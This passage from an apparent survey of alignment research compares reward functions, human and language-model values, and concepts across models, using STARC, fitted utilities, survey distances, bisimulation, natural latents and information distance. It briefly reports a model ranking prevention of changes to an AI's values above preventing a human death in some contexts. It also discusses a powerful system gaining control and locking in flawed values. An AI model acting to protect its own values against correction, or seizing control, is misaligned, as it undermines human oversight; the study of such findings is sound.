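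Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD in seven domains, including StarCraft II and a set of hospital records. They also inferred reward functions from the behaviour of different agents and used the distances to identify which agent each function came from. Functions from the same agent were more similar under SRRD, and functions from different agents more distinct, than under the earlier distances.

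They left STARC out of their approach because VAL needs a value function, and estimating one can take about as much computation as training a policy. Avoiding that computation was the original reason for comparing reward functions directly. The objection is fair for large environments, although VAL only has to evaluate one fixed policy, which the user can choose for convenience. Training a policy on every reward function would also bring back the problem of telling a bad reward function from failed training.

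### How much the uniqueness theorem settles

Two bilipschitz-equivalent distances can differ by any constant factor, and here the factors can be very large. The upper bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The lower bound depends on the size of the largest ball that fits inside the set of possible policies, which is tiny if some situations hardly ever arise.

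Suppose an agent can press left or right in each of two situations. Whatever it does, it faces the common situation 99.9% of the time and the rare one 0.1% of the time. The true function gives a reward of 1 for pressing left in either situation. A learned function gives the same rewards in the common situation, but rewards pressing right instead of left in the rare one. With VAL and ordinary Euclidean lengths, the two functions are at a right angle and their STARC distance is 1.41, the same as for unrelated functions, but the worst-case regret is only 0.2% of the range.

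Now suppose the true function gives a reward of 1 for pressing left in the rare situation but only 0.01 for pressing left in the common one, and the learned function gets the common situation wrong. The STARC distance is only 0.02 because the error affects small rewards, but the common situation comes up so often that optimising the learned function loses 91% of the range. STARC therefore puts this pair of functions 70 times closer together than the nearly harmless pair in the same environment. Both pairs satisfy the theorem only because $U$ is more than 30,000 times as large as $L$.

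The problem arises because ordinary Euclidean length gives every situation equal weight. We can fix this example by multiplying the rewards in each situation by its frequency before measuring lengths. The distance between the nearly harmless pair then falls from 1.41 to 0.002, and the disastrous pair becomes almost opposite. The weighted version is also a STARC distance, so two members of a supposedly unique family can give values for the same pair that differ by a factor of 700.

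Equal weights are hard to justify when we know which situations will occur, but there is a reasonable argument for them when we don't. How often a situation arises usually depends on the policy, and a policy that optimises a flawed reward may often reach situations that were rare in the data. Comparing two functions with equal weights tests whether they agree across most situations, which is some evidence of how well the learned function generalises. Choosing the weights is again a choice between average and worst-case distances, which the uniqueness theorem doesn't settle.

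The theorem also covers only a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions. Users can estimate STARC in continuous environments, but Skalse and colleagues leave proving the bounds there to future work. Language models technically qualify if answers have a maximum length, since each state is then one of finitely many texts. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{4000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, so constants that grow with the number of states would probably be useless.

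The theorem also largely assumes its conclusion. It requires a distance to track worst-case regret within constant factors, so every distance that qualifies must resemble worst-case regret. This requirement is sensible, and more useful for safety than anything the theorems about probability distributions assume. But Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of regret as fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might permit other distances. For instance, someone who only cares about fully optimised policies would want $R_1$ and $R_4$ to be at distance zero.

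### When nobody knows the reward function

All these distances need two explicit reward functions, but some agents may not have one. A common response is to infer a reward function from behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe two obstacles to this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind can't decide between them. The inference also requires a model of how the agent turns preferences into actions, and the standard models are too simple to capture how people take risks and discount the future. These obstacles are greater for human values, which have no agreed reward function.

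Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, show that what an observer can learn depends on the distance used. They study an observer who watches a learner discover by trial and error which actions are best. If the learner's average loss per step shrinks to zero, the observer can soon predict a best action by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the only valuable one. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of all the rewards. For example, a learner who settles on the third action might have $R_1$ or $R_4$, and their later behaviour may never reveal which.

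An agent that keeps making mistakes can reveal more about its reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a *Boltzmann-rational* learner, which comes to choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly rewards affect its choices. How often it takes each action then shows how much it values that action relative to the others. This suggests using the KL divergence between the policies that reward functions produce as another distance between those functions. With $\beta=1$ and $R_1$ as the true function, the divergence is 0.12 nats for $R_2$, 0.15 for $R_4$ and 0.32 for $R_3$.

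$R_2$ is no longer at distance zero from $R_1$. The gaps between its rewards are twice as large, so an agent with $R_2$ takes the best action 87% of the time, compared with 67% for an agent with $R_1$. Scaling a reward function is harmless only if all we care about is how it ranks policies. It changes the behavior of an agent that is more careful when more is at stake.

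## Comparing the values of people and language models

Researchers don't have explicit reward functions for people or language models, so they compare observable behavior, such as how a person or model ranks a list, answers a survey, chooses between two outcomes or judges which cases are alike. When they write that a model "prefers" an outcome, they mean it chooses that outcome more often, which doesn't necessarily imply that it wants anything.

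### Rankings

Suppose a person ranks four values, from most to least important, as honesty, kindness, freedom and tidiness. Three models give these rankings:

| Model | Ranking | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| X | kindness, honesty, freedom, tidiness | 1 of 6 |
| Y | honesty, kindness, tidiness, freedom | 1 of 6 |
| Z | tidiness, honesty, kindness, freedom | 3 of 6 |

The last column is the *Kendall distance* from the person's ranking, a metric equal to the smallest number of swaps of adjacent items needed to turn one ranking into the other. The *Kemeny distance* also allows ties, and counts 2 for each reversed pair and 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking.

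In 1962 John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved that this is the only distance that meets a short list of conditions. One condition is that if two rankings differ only within a block of neighbouring items, the distance depends only on how they order that block. Models X and Y are therefore equally far from the person, although X disagrees about what matters most and Y only about what matters least. Anyone who wants disagreements at the top of the list to count more has to reject this condition and decide how much more they should count.

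Comparing a model with a group requires a single ranking for the group. Kemeny proposed using the ranking with the smallest total distance to the members' rankings. But if three people rank three items as ABC, BCA and CAB, each of those rankings has a total Kendall distance of 4, and no ranking has a smaller total. A model that answers ABC is then at distance 0 or 2 from the group, depending on how we break the tie.

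Rankings also leave out strength of preference. Someone who barely prefers honesty to kindness ranks the two in the same order as someone who would sacrifice almost any kindness for honesty.

### Survey answers

Surveys handle disagreement within a group better, because they give a distribution of answers. Researchers put the same multiple-choice question to a model, record the probability it assigns to each option, and compare it with the share of people who chose that option.

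In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare language models' answers to 1,498 US opinion poll questions with those of US demographic groups. They found that the models differed from the groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The same year, Esin Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare a model's answers with those of people in many countries. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

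The two measures can give different results because only the Wasserstein distance uses the order of the options. Suppose half of a population strongly agrees with a statement and half agrees. Two models each strongly agree half the time, but the rest of the time the first disagrees and the second strongly disagrees. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the population is 0.35 for both. If neighbouring options are all one step apart, the Wasserstein distance is half a step for the first model and a whole step for the second.

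A model can be at distance zero from a population without having the values of anyone in it. If 60% of people always say yes to a question and 40% always say no, a model that says yes at random 60% of the time matches them perfectly, though no person answers that way. Comparing one question at a time also misses correlations between answers. If half of a population says yes to two questions and the other half says no to both, a model that answers each at random with equal odds matches the population on each question but often says yes to one and no to the other.

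*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that a model should count as a diverse population, whose values are a distribution that shifts with context and reasoning. This makes it more sensible to compare a model with a population of people. It also means that researchers have to choose the contexts, just as they have to choose the prompts when comparing outputs.

### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

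A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, 20 times per pair, with each outcome listed first in half of the trials. The questions covered about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

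Their statistical model treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, it divides the gap between their means by $s$, the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s},\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

The model chooses $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $z$. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time.

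Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted its more frequent choice in 92.0% of pairs not used in the fit, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. The utilities of more capable models fitted their choices better and were more alike, as measured by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of utilities).

The team also estimated exchange rates between goods by fitting the curve $a\ln N+b$ to the utility of $N$ units of each good. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

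They also placed politicians on the same map, using one language model to play all of them. The simulated utilities of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. These correlations reflect the model's impressions of the politicians, and nobody has checked them against the politicians themselves.

The fit mainly tests whether a model orders outcomes consistently, which is easier than giving them utilities of consistent size. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay \$30 for one item and \$20 for another, they should be indifferent to swapping the first for the second plus \$10. The models' answers departed from this pattern, and the team concluded that no single utility function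 can faithfully summarise them. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it suggests caution about exchange rates, which depend on the sizes of utilities as well as their order.

Utilities also represent some moral views poorly. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an absolute prohibition, such as never killing an innocent person, needs an infinite value.

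### Why utilities need a normalisation

Adding 5 to every $\mu$ in the formula, or multiplying every $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by 10, doesn't change the choice probabilities, so even unlimited data can't determine the zero or the unit of a model's utilities. A common solution is to set the typical $\sigma$ to 1, but this uses the model's own inconsistency as the unit. A model that chooses more consistently then gets larger gaps between its utilities, whether or not its preferences are stronger in any other sense.

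Any distance between two agents' utilities depends on how the utilities are normalised. For example, a person might assign utilities of (0, 1, 2, 3) to losing their home, no change, a small prize and a large prize, while agent A assigns (0, 3, 4, 5) and agent B assigns (0, 1, 1, 2) to the same outcomes.

| Normalisation | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearer to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 | 1.41 | B |
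| Worst outcome 0, best 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | B |
| Mean 0, length 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | A |
| No change 0, best outcome 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | B |
| Order only (Kemeny) | 0 | 1 | A |

The first four rows use Euclidean distance. If the agents choose only among gambles on these four outcomes, STARC's regret bounds justify the third row, up to constant factors. But a list of outcomes is usually a sample of what an agent might face, and adding an outcome can change the mean and the length. Adding a nuclear war to the list would also bring the values of all the everyday outcomes closer together in the second row.

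Respondents given the same list of outcomes may still make different assumptions about the current state of the world. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may give a low utility to the news that cancer has been cured if it assumes this has already happened. For this reason, they describe utilities from different models as "not perfectly comparable", though they report little distortion in practice.

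In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared one model's utilities in different contexts by giving the outcome "no change" a utility of 0 in each context. They rejected centring each context on its own average, because a real change in the utilities of a few outcomes would then shift all the others. The choice of zero affects the exchange rate between two outcomes, which they define as the ratio of the outcomes' utilities. For example, utilities of 4 and 2 have a ratio of 2, but moving the zero down by 2 makes them 6 and 4, with a ratio of 1.5.

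### Whether measured values are stable

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and after long passages of unrelated programming work. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these conditions.

Trhlik and colleagues changed the task instead of the wording. They asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models could reason briefly before answering. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each context.

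The average rank correlation between contexts was 0.96, but easy comparisons largely determine this score. Nearly everyone prefers saving a life to getting money, and getting money to owing it. If the 50 outcomes formed five blocks of ten, and a model kept the blocks in order but shuffled the outcomes within each block at random, we would also expect a correlation of 0.96. The models did much better than random shuffling within most domains, but some orders changed a lot. For outcomes about human life, the correlation between Qwen's two most different contexts was only 0.42.

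On average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing a change to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. When the model had no task, preventing the change ranked below preventing one death in any of the seven regions.

Exchange rates also varied across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. This somewhat overstates the effect of context, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed. Ratios also become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to that of "no change". Still, context had a much bigger effect than wording in a related experiment on how one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked countries. Changing the context made a significant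 difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing. Changing the randomness of sampling did so in 5%, which is about the rate expected by chance.

Survey answers seem less robust than fitted utilities. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to five models and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

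The team also prompted models to answer as people from 15 countries would. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another, or 1.94 times with an optimised prompt. These comparisons put the models at a slight disadvantage because a country's figure averages many people, which pulls it towards the middle of the scale. A single person's answers might also be further from the national averages than those averages are from one another. But neither point explains why changing the format changes a model's answers.

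Khan and colleagues also revisited the finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, the model chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a model with no preference tends to pick the option in the same position, first or second, regardless of content, which averages to 50–50 across both orders. They also note that a model may deny ranking lives when asked directly, even though its choices show a pattern. The neutral answers could therefore reflect training to give the acceptable reply. Neither experiment shows which answer would guide the model in a decision with real consequences.

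Fitted utilities predict some of a model's choices, but there is little sign that models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, matched the highest-utility option over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) told models that a piece of work would have good or bad consequences, as ranked by each model's own utilities. Judges who didn't know which consequence a model had been offered found its work no better when the consequence was one it ranked highly.

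Some researchers measure the gap between statements and actions directly. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) codes a model's stance on each of ten values as −1, 0 or 1, once from what it states and once from what it does, then adds up the absolute differences and divides by 20. A value that doesn't come up counts as 0, so a model that endorses all ten values but expresses none of them in its actions has a distance of only 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. *ValueCompass* (2024) uses a similar sum to compare people with models on 56 values. Both measures give every value equal weight, regardless of its importance.

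### Values as regions in a space of concepts

Martin Peterson and Peter Gärdenfors proposed another approach in 2023, based on Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. Researchers start with a space in which similar things are close together. As *Cheaper Spaces* explains, they then find the best example of each concept, its prototype, such as a typical red or a typical orange, and assign every point to the nearest one. This divides the space into one region per concept. Peterson and Gärdenfors treat values and norms as regions too, so they can measure alignment geometrically.

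Suppose moral cases lie along a line, with a typical privacy case at 0 and a typical safety case at 4. People treat cases below 2 as matters of privacy and the rest as matters of safety. If an AI system's safety prototype is at 3, its boundary is at 1.5, and it will treat cases between 1.5 and 2 as matters of safety rather than privacy. The two safety prototypes are 1 apart, but the practical effect depends on how many real cases fall between 1.5 and 2 and how much is at stake in them.

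This approach can show which kinds of cases cause disagreement, unlike a single score for a whole survey. However, the regions show only which value applies to a case, not how strongly it applies. The result also depends on how the space represents similarity between cases. People might judge two medical cases similar because both involve children, or different because only one patient consented, so someone has to decide how much each feature counts.

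### Does a good distance presuppose the values?

Some alignment researchers object that a distance measure suited to a problem about values itself depends on value judgments, so defining it is about as hard as stating the values.

If we want an AI system to do its job while changing the world as little as possible, we need a distance between possible worlds, and we can't define one without saying what matters to people. For example, the distance has to ignore the countless air molecules that any action moves, but count a broken family heirloom. Image classifiers raise a smaller version of the problem. Changing a few pixels slightly can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, and researchers would like to prove that no small change can do this. But they need a definition of "small" that matches how people see, because a small change in pixel values can sometimes alter what a picture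 shows.

On this view, reducing a philosophical problem to "find the right distance" feels like progress but often just moves the problem.

One reply is that people needn't write the distance down, because a machine can learn it from examples. Nobody has a good formula for how alike two faces are, but a face recognition network can learn to put photos of the same person close together. Similarly, people could judge which of two outcomes is more like a third without being able to explain why. This answers the claim that a useful distance must be as hard to state as the values. It helps less when we need a guarantee, because a proof about a learned distance is only as reliable as the learning. People must also supply the right judgements, so they still have to express the values, though through examples instead of a formula.

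We can also avoid the problem by requiring more closeness than we need. Total variation distance requires no judgement about which behaviours matter, and a small value limits the change in all of them. However, it counts a harmless change of style as much as a dangerous change. The objection is therefore most serious if we want to permit large harmless changes but forbid small harmful ones.

### How much a small error in values costs

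Even a good distance measure wouldn't show how much a given distance matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out a single component of human values could ruin the future. For example, a powerful system that valued everything we do except novelty might fill the universe with one optimal experience, repeated forever.

Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources between novelty $n$ and comfort $c$, and people value the result at $\sqrt{nc}$. People would choose 50 units of each, but the system maximises $n^w c^{1-w}$, so it spends $100w$ units on novelty.

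| Weight $w$ on novelty | Value to people, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 20% |
| 0 | 0% |

Reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.4 loses 2% of the maximum value, while reducing it from 0.01 to 0 loses the remaining 20%. These losses also depend on how the components combine. If people valued the result at $\sqrt n+\sqrt c$ instead, a system that ignored novelty would still achieve 71% of the maximum value.

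Critics of the fragility argument reply that its examples involve someone writing down human values and forgetting an item. A written description of a face might omit the nostrils, but a system that learns from thousands of photos rarely leaves them out. Learned values might have slightly wrong weights without missing anything important. If the relative weights in the example were wrong by a factor of 2.47, the median shift in exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues found, people would lose only about 9% of the value. This analogy is loose, though, and a list of 50 outcomes can't reveal that something is missing from a model's values if nobody put it on the list.

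Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a small average error on familiar cases is weak evidence about extreme ones. A learned model of faces is accurate on ordinary photos, but the image it scores highest may not look like a face. Similarly, a powerful optimiser would search for the future that its learned values score highest, and could end up with one where those values are wrong.

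The two sides also assume different things about power and time. The fragility argument is most convincing if one system quickly gains control and keeps its values forever. Critics expect many systems that people can keep correcting, much as laws and social pressure restrain companies whose goals differ from the public's. Suppose the system in the example gives novelty no weight and each year moves 10% of the spending on novelty to comfort. If people restore 30% of the shortfall from 50 each year, spending on novelty settles at 37.5 and they keep 97% of the value. If they restore only 1%, they keep 42%, even though the error in the system's values is the same.

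The resources needed to produce each good also matter. Suppose a system adds up the good it creates, and values one flourishing human life as much as 10,000 units of bare pleasure. It will use all its resources to create human lives if a life takes as many resources as 1,000 units of pleasure, but will create only pleasure if a life takes as many as a million units. The distance between the system's utility function and people's would be the same in both cases, but the distance between the futures they would choose could be small in one and enormous in the other.

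## Systems that use different concepts, and distances between programs

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same outcome. Like every other divergence between beliefs, it requires a shared set of outcomes, which two systems don't have if they divide up the world differently.

Suppose a robot's model of a corridor has four squares. The robot can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which is square 4. The robot then learns that the corridor has five squares. We can't compute KL divergence between a distribution over four positions and one over five, because we have no matching pairs of probabilities to compare. Matching the squares by number would send the robot to square 4 of the new corridor, one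 step short of the end.

Merging squares doesn't solve this either. If we merge squares 2 and 3 of the longer corridor, a step right from the merged square only sometimes leads out of it, whereas in the four-square model a step right always leads to the next square unless there is a wall.

We can still compare what the models predict about the sensor. If every position is equally likely, the four-square model gives the three readings probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the five-square model gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The total variation distance is therefore 0.1. But the robot can't work out from this distance how to pursue a goal that refers to squares in a model it has abandoned.

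### Choosing a translation by KL divergence

The corridor example comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An *ontology* here is the set of states or objects that a model uses to describe the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is undefined. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects. Defining goals by sensor readings would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc objects that readings are only a proxy for what we want and that the agent may manipulate them.

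His proposal uses two maps. The map $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and $\psi$ does the reverse. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that $\phi$ assigns to it. To choose the maps, let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be tables of the old and new models' transition probabilities for action $x$, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be tables of their sensor probabilities. The best maps minimise

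$$\sum_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+\mathrm{KL}(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\mathrm{KL}(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

where the KL divergence between two tables is the sum over their columns, one for each state. The first term compares the new model's prediction with one made by translating into the old model, taking the action there and translating back.

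The best maps from ten runs of a simple search matched the two corridors' left ends and their right ends. Squares 2 and 4 of the longer corridor mapped to squares 2 and 3 of the shorter one, and the middle square mapped to either with about equal probability. The robot's goal therefore moves to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. If the goal had been square 3 of the shorter corridor, the translated utility would be 1 on square 4 of the longer one and about 0.5 on its middle square.

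The translation loses some information. If we use these maps to predict the result of a step right from the middle square, we get a 50% chance of reaching the right end and only a 36% chance of reaching square 4, even though the step always leads to square 4.

The minimum value of the formula could serve as a distance between models. Like the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, it compares internal structures without needing matching labels. But de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions. It is also too slow for large models, and the search can get stuck on poor maps.

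A deeper problem is that the maps depend only on what the models predict. Swapping an original painting with a perfect copy that looks and behaves the same doesn't change the formula, even if the utility function assigns value only to the original.

### Bisimulation metrics

Another approach treats states as similar if they lead to similar rewards. It builds on *bisimulation*. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) explains that computer scientists devised bisimulation to decide whether any test could tell two processes apart by the labels they generate. In a decision process with rewards, two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states.

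Exact bisimulation is too strict for estimated probabilities. Suppose one state leads to a win 50% of the time and another 51% of the time. They aren't bisimilar, although they are almost equally good. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance that satisfies

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big[(1-\gamma)\,|r_s^a-r_{s'}^a|+\gamma\,W_d(P_s^a,P_{s'}^a)\Big]$$

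Here $r_s^a$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, between 0 and 1, and $P_s^a$ is the distribution of next states. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between distributions, using $d$ itself as the distance between states. The definition is circular, but we can calculate $d$ by starting with zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, if a win earns 1 at every later step and a loss earns nothing, the distance between the two states is 0.009. $d$ is a pseudometric, and it is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar.

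Ferns and colleagues prove that the best achievable values of two states differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, this bound is 0.09, which is exactly the difference in value. The bound is weaker if we use the distance to simplify a model by merging all states within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen state. At this discount factor, the resulting error in value is at most $200\varepsilon$. Since values can't exceed 10, this bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05.

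The original method assumes one known decision process, but we can treat the two corridors as disconnected parts of a single process. (*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops a version for states of different processes.) Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at the right end of either corridor and 0 everywhere else. The formula takes the maximum over actions, including bad ones, so the two right ends are 0.25 apart even though a robot could stay at either one and earn the same total. For example, if a robot in each corridor takes four steps left from the right end and then three steps right, the one in the shorter corridor is back at its right end, while the other is one step short.

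The left end of the shorter corridor is also closer to square 2 of the longer corridor (distance 0.35) than to the longer corridor's left end (0.38), because it and square 2 are both three steps from the reward. The metric matches states by their relation to reward, whereas de Blanc's maps also used the sensor.

Comparing actions by name can also put two mirror-image states far apart, if the rewarding action is "left" in one and "right" in the other. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) includes a distance between state–action pairs, which can compare "left" in one state with "right" in the other. It also includes a version that uses one fixed policy instead of the worst-case action.

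Neither change resolves an ontological crisis, because every version needs rewards in both models. To compare the corridors, we had to decide that the reward in the longer one was at its right end, which is what the robot needed to find out.

### Natural latents

We can also ask which concepts are sure to translate from one system to another. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the temperature behind several thermometer readings. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain those observations with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

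They require each agent's latent to explain everything that connects the observations, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know the latent. They call this *mediation*. They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that it can be worked out from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is *natural*.

To prove this, suppose we know Bob's latent. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent, so anything calculated from $X_1$ is independent of anything calculated from $X_2$. Alice's latent can be calculated from either, so it is independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single fixed value. Bob's latent therefore determines hers. For the converse, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since the two are independent once either is known. If Alice's latent is a function of whichever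 he picks, it must be a function of each observation separately.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximately natural latent, because we can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent once we know it. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other, so the agents have essentially the same concept.

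The result tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias can predict that majority with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty, compared with about 1 bit for someone who knows nothing.

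Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Suppose two sensors each show 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. The only quantity you can work out with certainty from either sensor alone is a constant, which doesn't explain why they usually agree. If Alice uses the first reading as her latent and Bob uses the second, knowing Bob's latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, out of 1 bit in total.

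The assumptions also exclude some of the most important cases. The agents must agree on how to divide the world into separate observations and must make the same predictions, which the two corridor models don't. Even then, the theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that neural networks largely converge on common representations, but the later studies of that hypothesis support only agreement on coarse groupings.

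People may value things that are not natural latents. For example, a painting's owner may care a great deal about whether it is the original, even if no other part of the world contains a record of that.

### Kolmogorov complexity and information distance

We can avoid choosing concepts by measuring how much information it takes to turn one object into another. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a string of a million random coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. The conditional complexity $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given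 $y$.

Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, define the *information distance* between $x$ and $y$ as the length of the shortest program that turns either into the other. They prove that, up to a logarithmic error, it equals

$$E(x,y)=\max\{K(x\mid y),\,K(y\mid x)\}$$

Converting $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$ doesn't require separate information for each direction. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are unrelated random strings of equal length, a single string with a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere works for both, because flipping the marked bits of either $x$ or $y$ gives the other.

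Bauwens (2018), in *Information Distance Revisited*, argues for the general case as follows. We draw a line between two strings whenever programs shorter than $n$ bits can produce each from the other. Every string has fewer than $2^n$ lines, because there are fewer than $2^n$ such programs. We can therefore colour the lines with $2^{n+1}$ colours so that lines that meet at a string have different colours. Given one string and a colour, we can follow the line to the other string, so the colour's $(n+1)$-bit name works as a program in both directions.

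Information distance depends heavily on size. Two strings of a million bits that differ by 1,000 bits of information are nearly the same, while two strings of 1,000 bits at that distance have nothing in common. The *normalised information distance* corrects for this:

$$N(x,y)=\frac{E(x,y)}{\max\{K(x),\,K(y)\}}$$

It runs from about 0 to about 1 and satisfies the axioms of a metric up to small errors.

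Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, prove that it is at least as small as every distance in a broad class. A distance $f$ belongs to the class if it meets these conditions:

- It is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1.
- It is *upper semicomputable*, meaning that a computer can produce a series of upper limits that close in on its value.
- For every string $x$ and every $e$ from 0 to 1, fewer than $2^{eK(x)+1}$ strings are within $e$ of $x$. This rules out trivial distances, such as one that puts every two strings ½ apart.

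For every such $f$, the theorem states that

$$N(x,y)\le f(x,y)+\frac{c}{\min\{K(x),K(y)\}}$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on the strings. To see why, suppose $f(x,y)=e$ and $x$ is the simpler string. A computer given $x$ can list the strings within $e$ of it. The list has fewer than $2^{eK(x)+1}$ entries, so about $eK(x)$ bits are enough to give the position of $y$. Therefore $K(y\mid x)$ is at most about $eK(x)$, and dividing by the larger complexity gives a result of at most about $e$.

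This universality result is impressive because it applies to music, genomes and computer programs without requiring any knowledge specific to them. If two objects are close under any distance in the class, they are also close under $N$. $N$ is a lower limit for the class but not a member of it, because it isn't upper semicomputable. For short strings, the unknown constant $c$ can dominate the comparison.

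### Why nobody can compute it

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. If a program could compute it, another program could search for the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits and print it. That search program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020), in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*, use a similar argument to show that no program can produce lower bounds that converge to $N$. If one could, a short program could use those bounds to find two long strings more than ½ apart, since such strings exist. But because one short program would produce both strings, each would be easy to get from the other, and their distance would be almost zero. They also show that no method that approaches its answer from only one side can guarantee an error smaller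 than ½ for every pair, which is about the error of always answering ½.

In practice, researchers replace $K$ with the size $C$ of a compressed file and calculate the *normalised compression distance*:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-C(x)}{C(y)}$$

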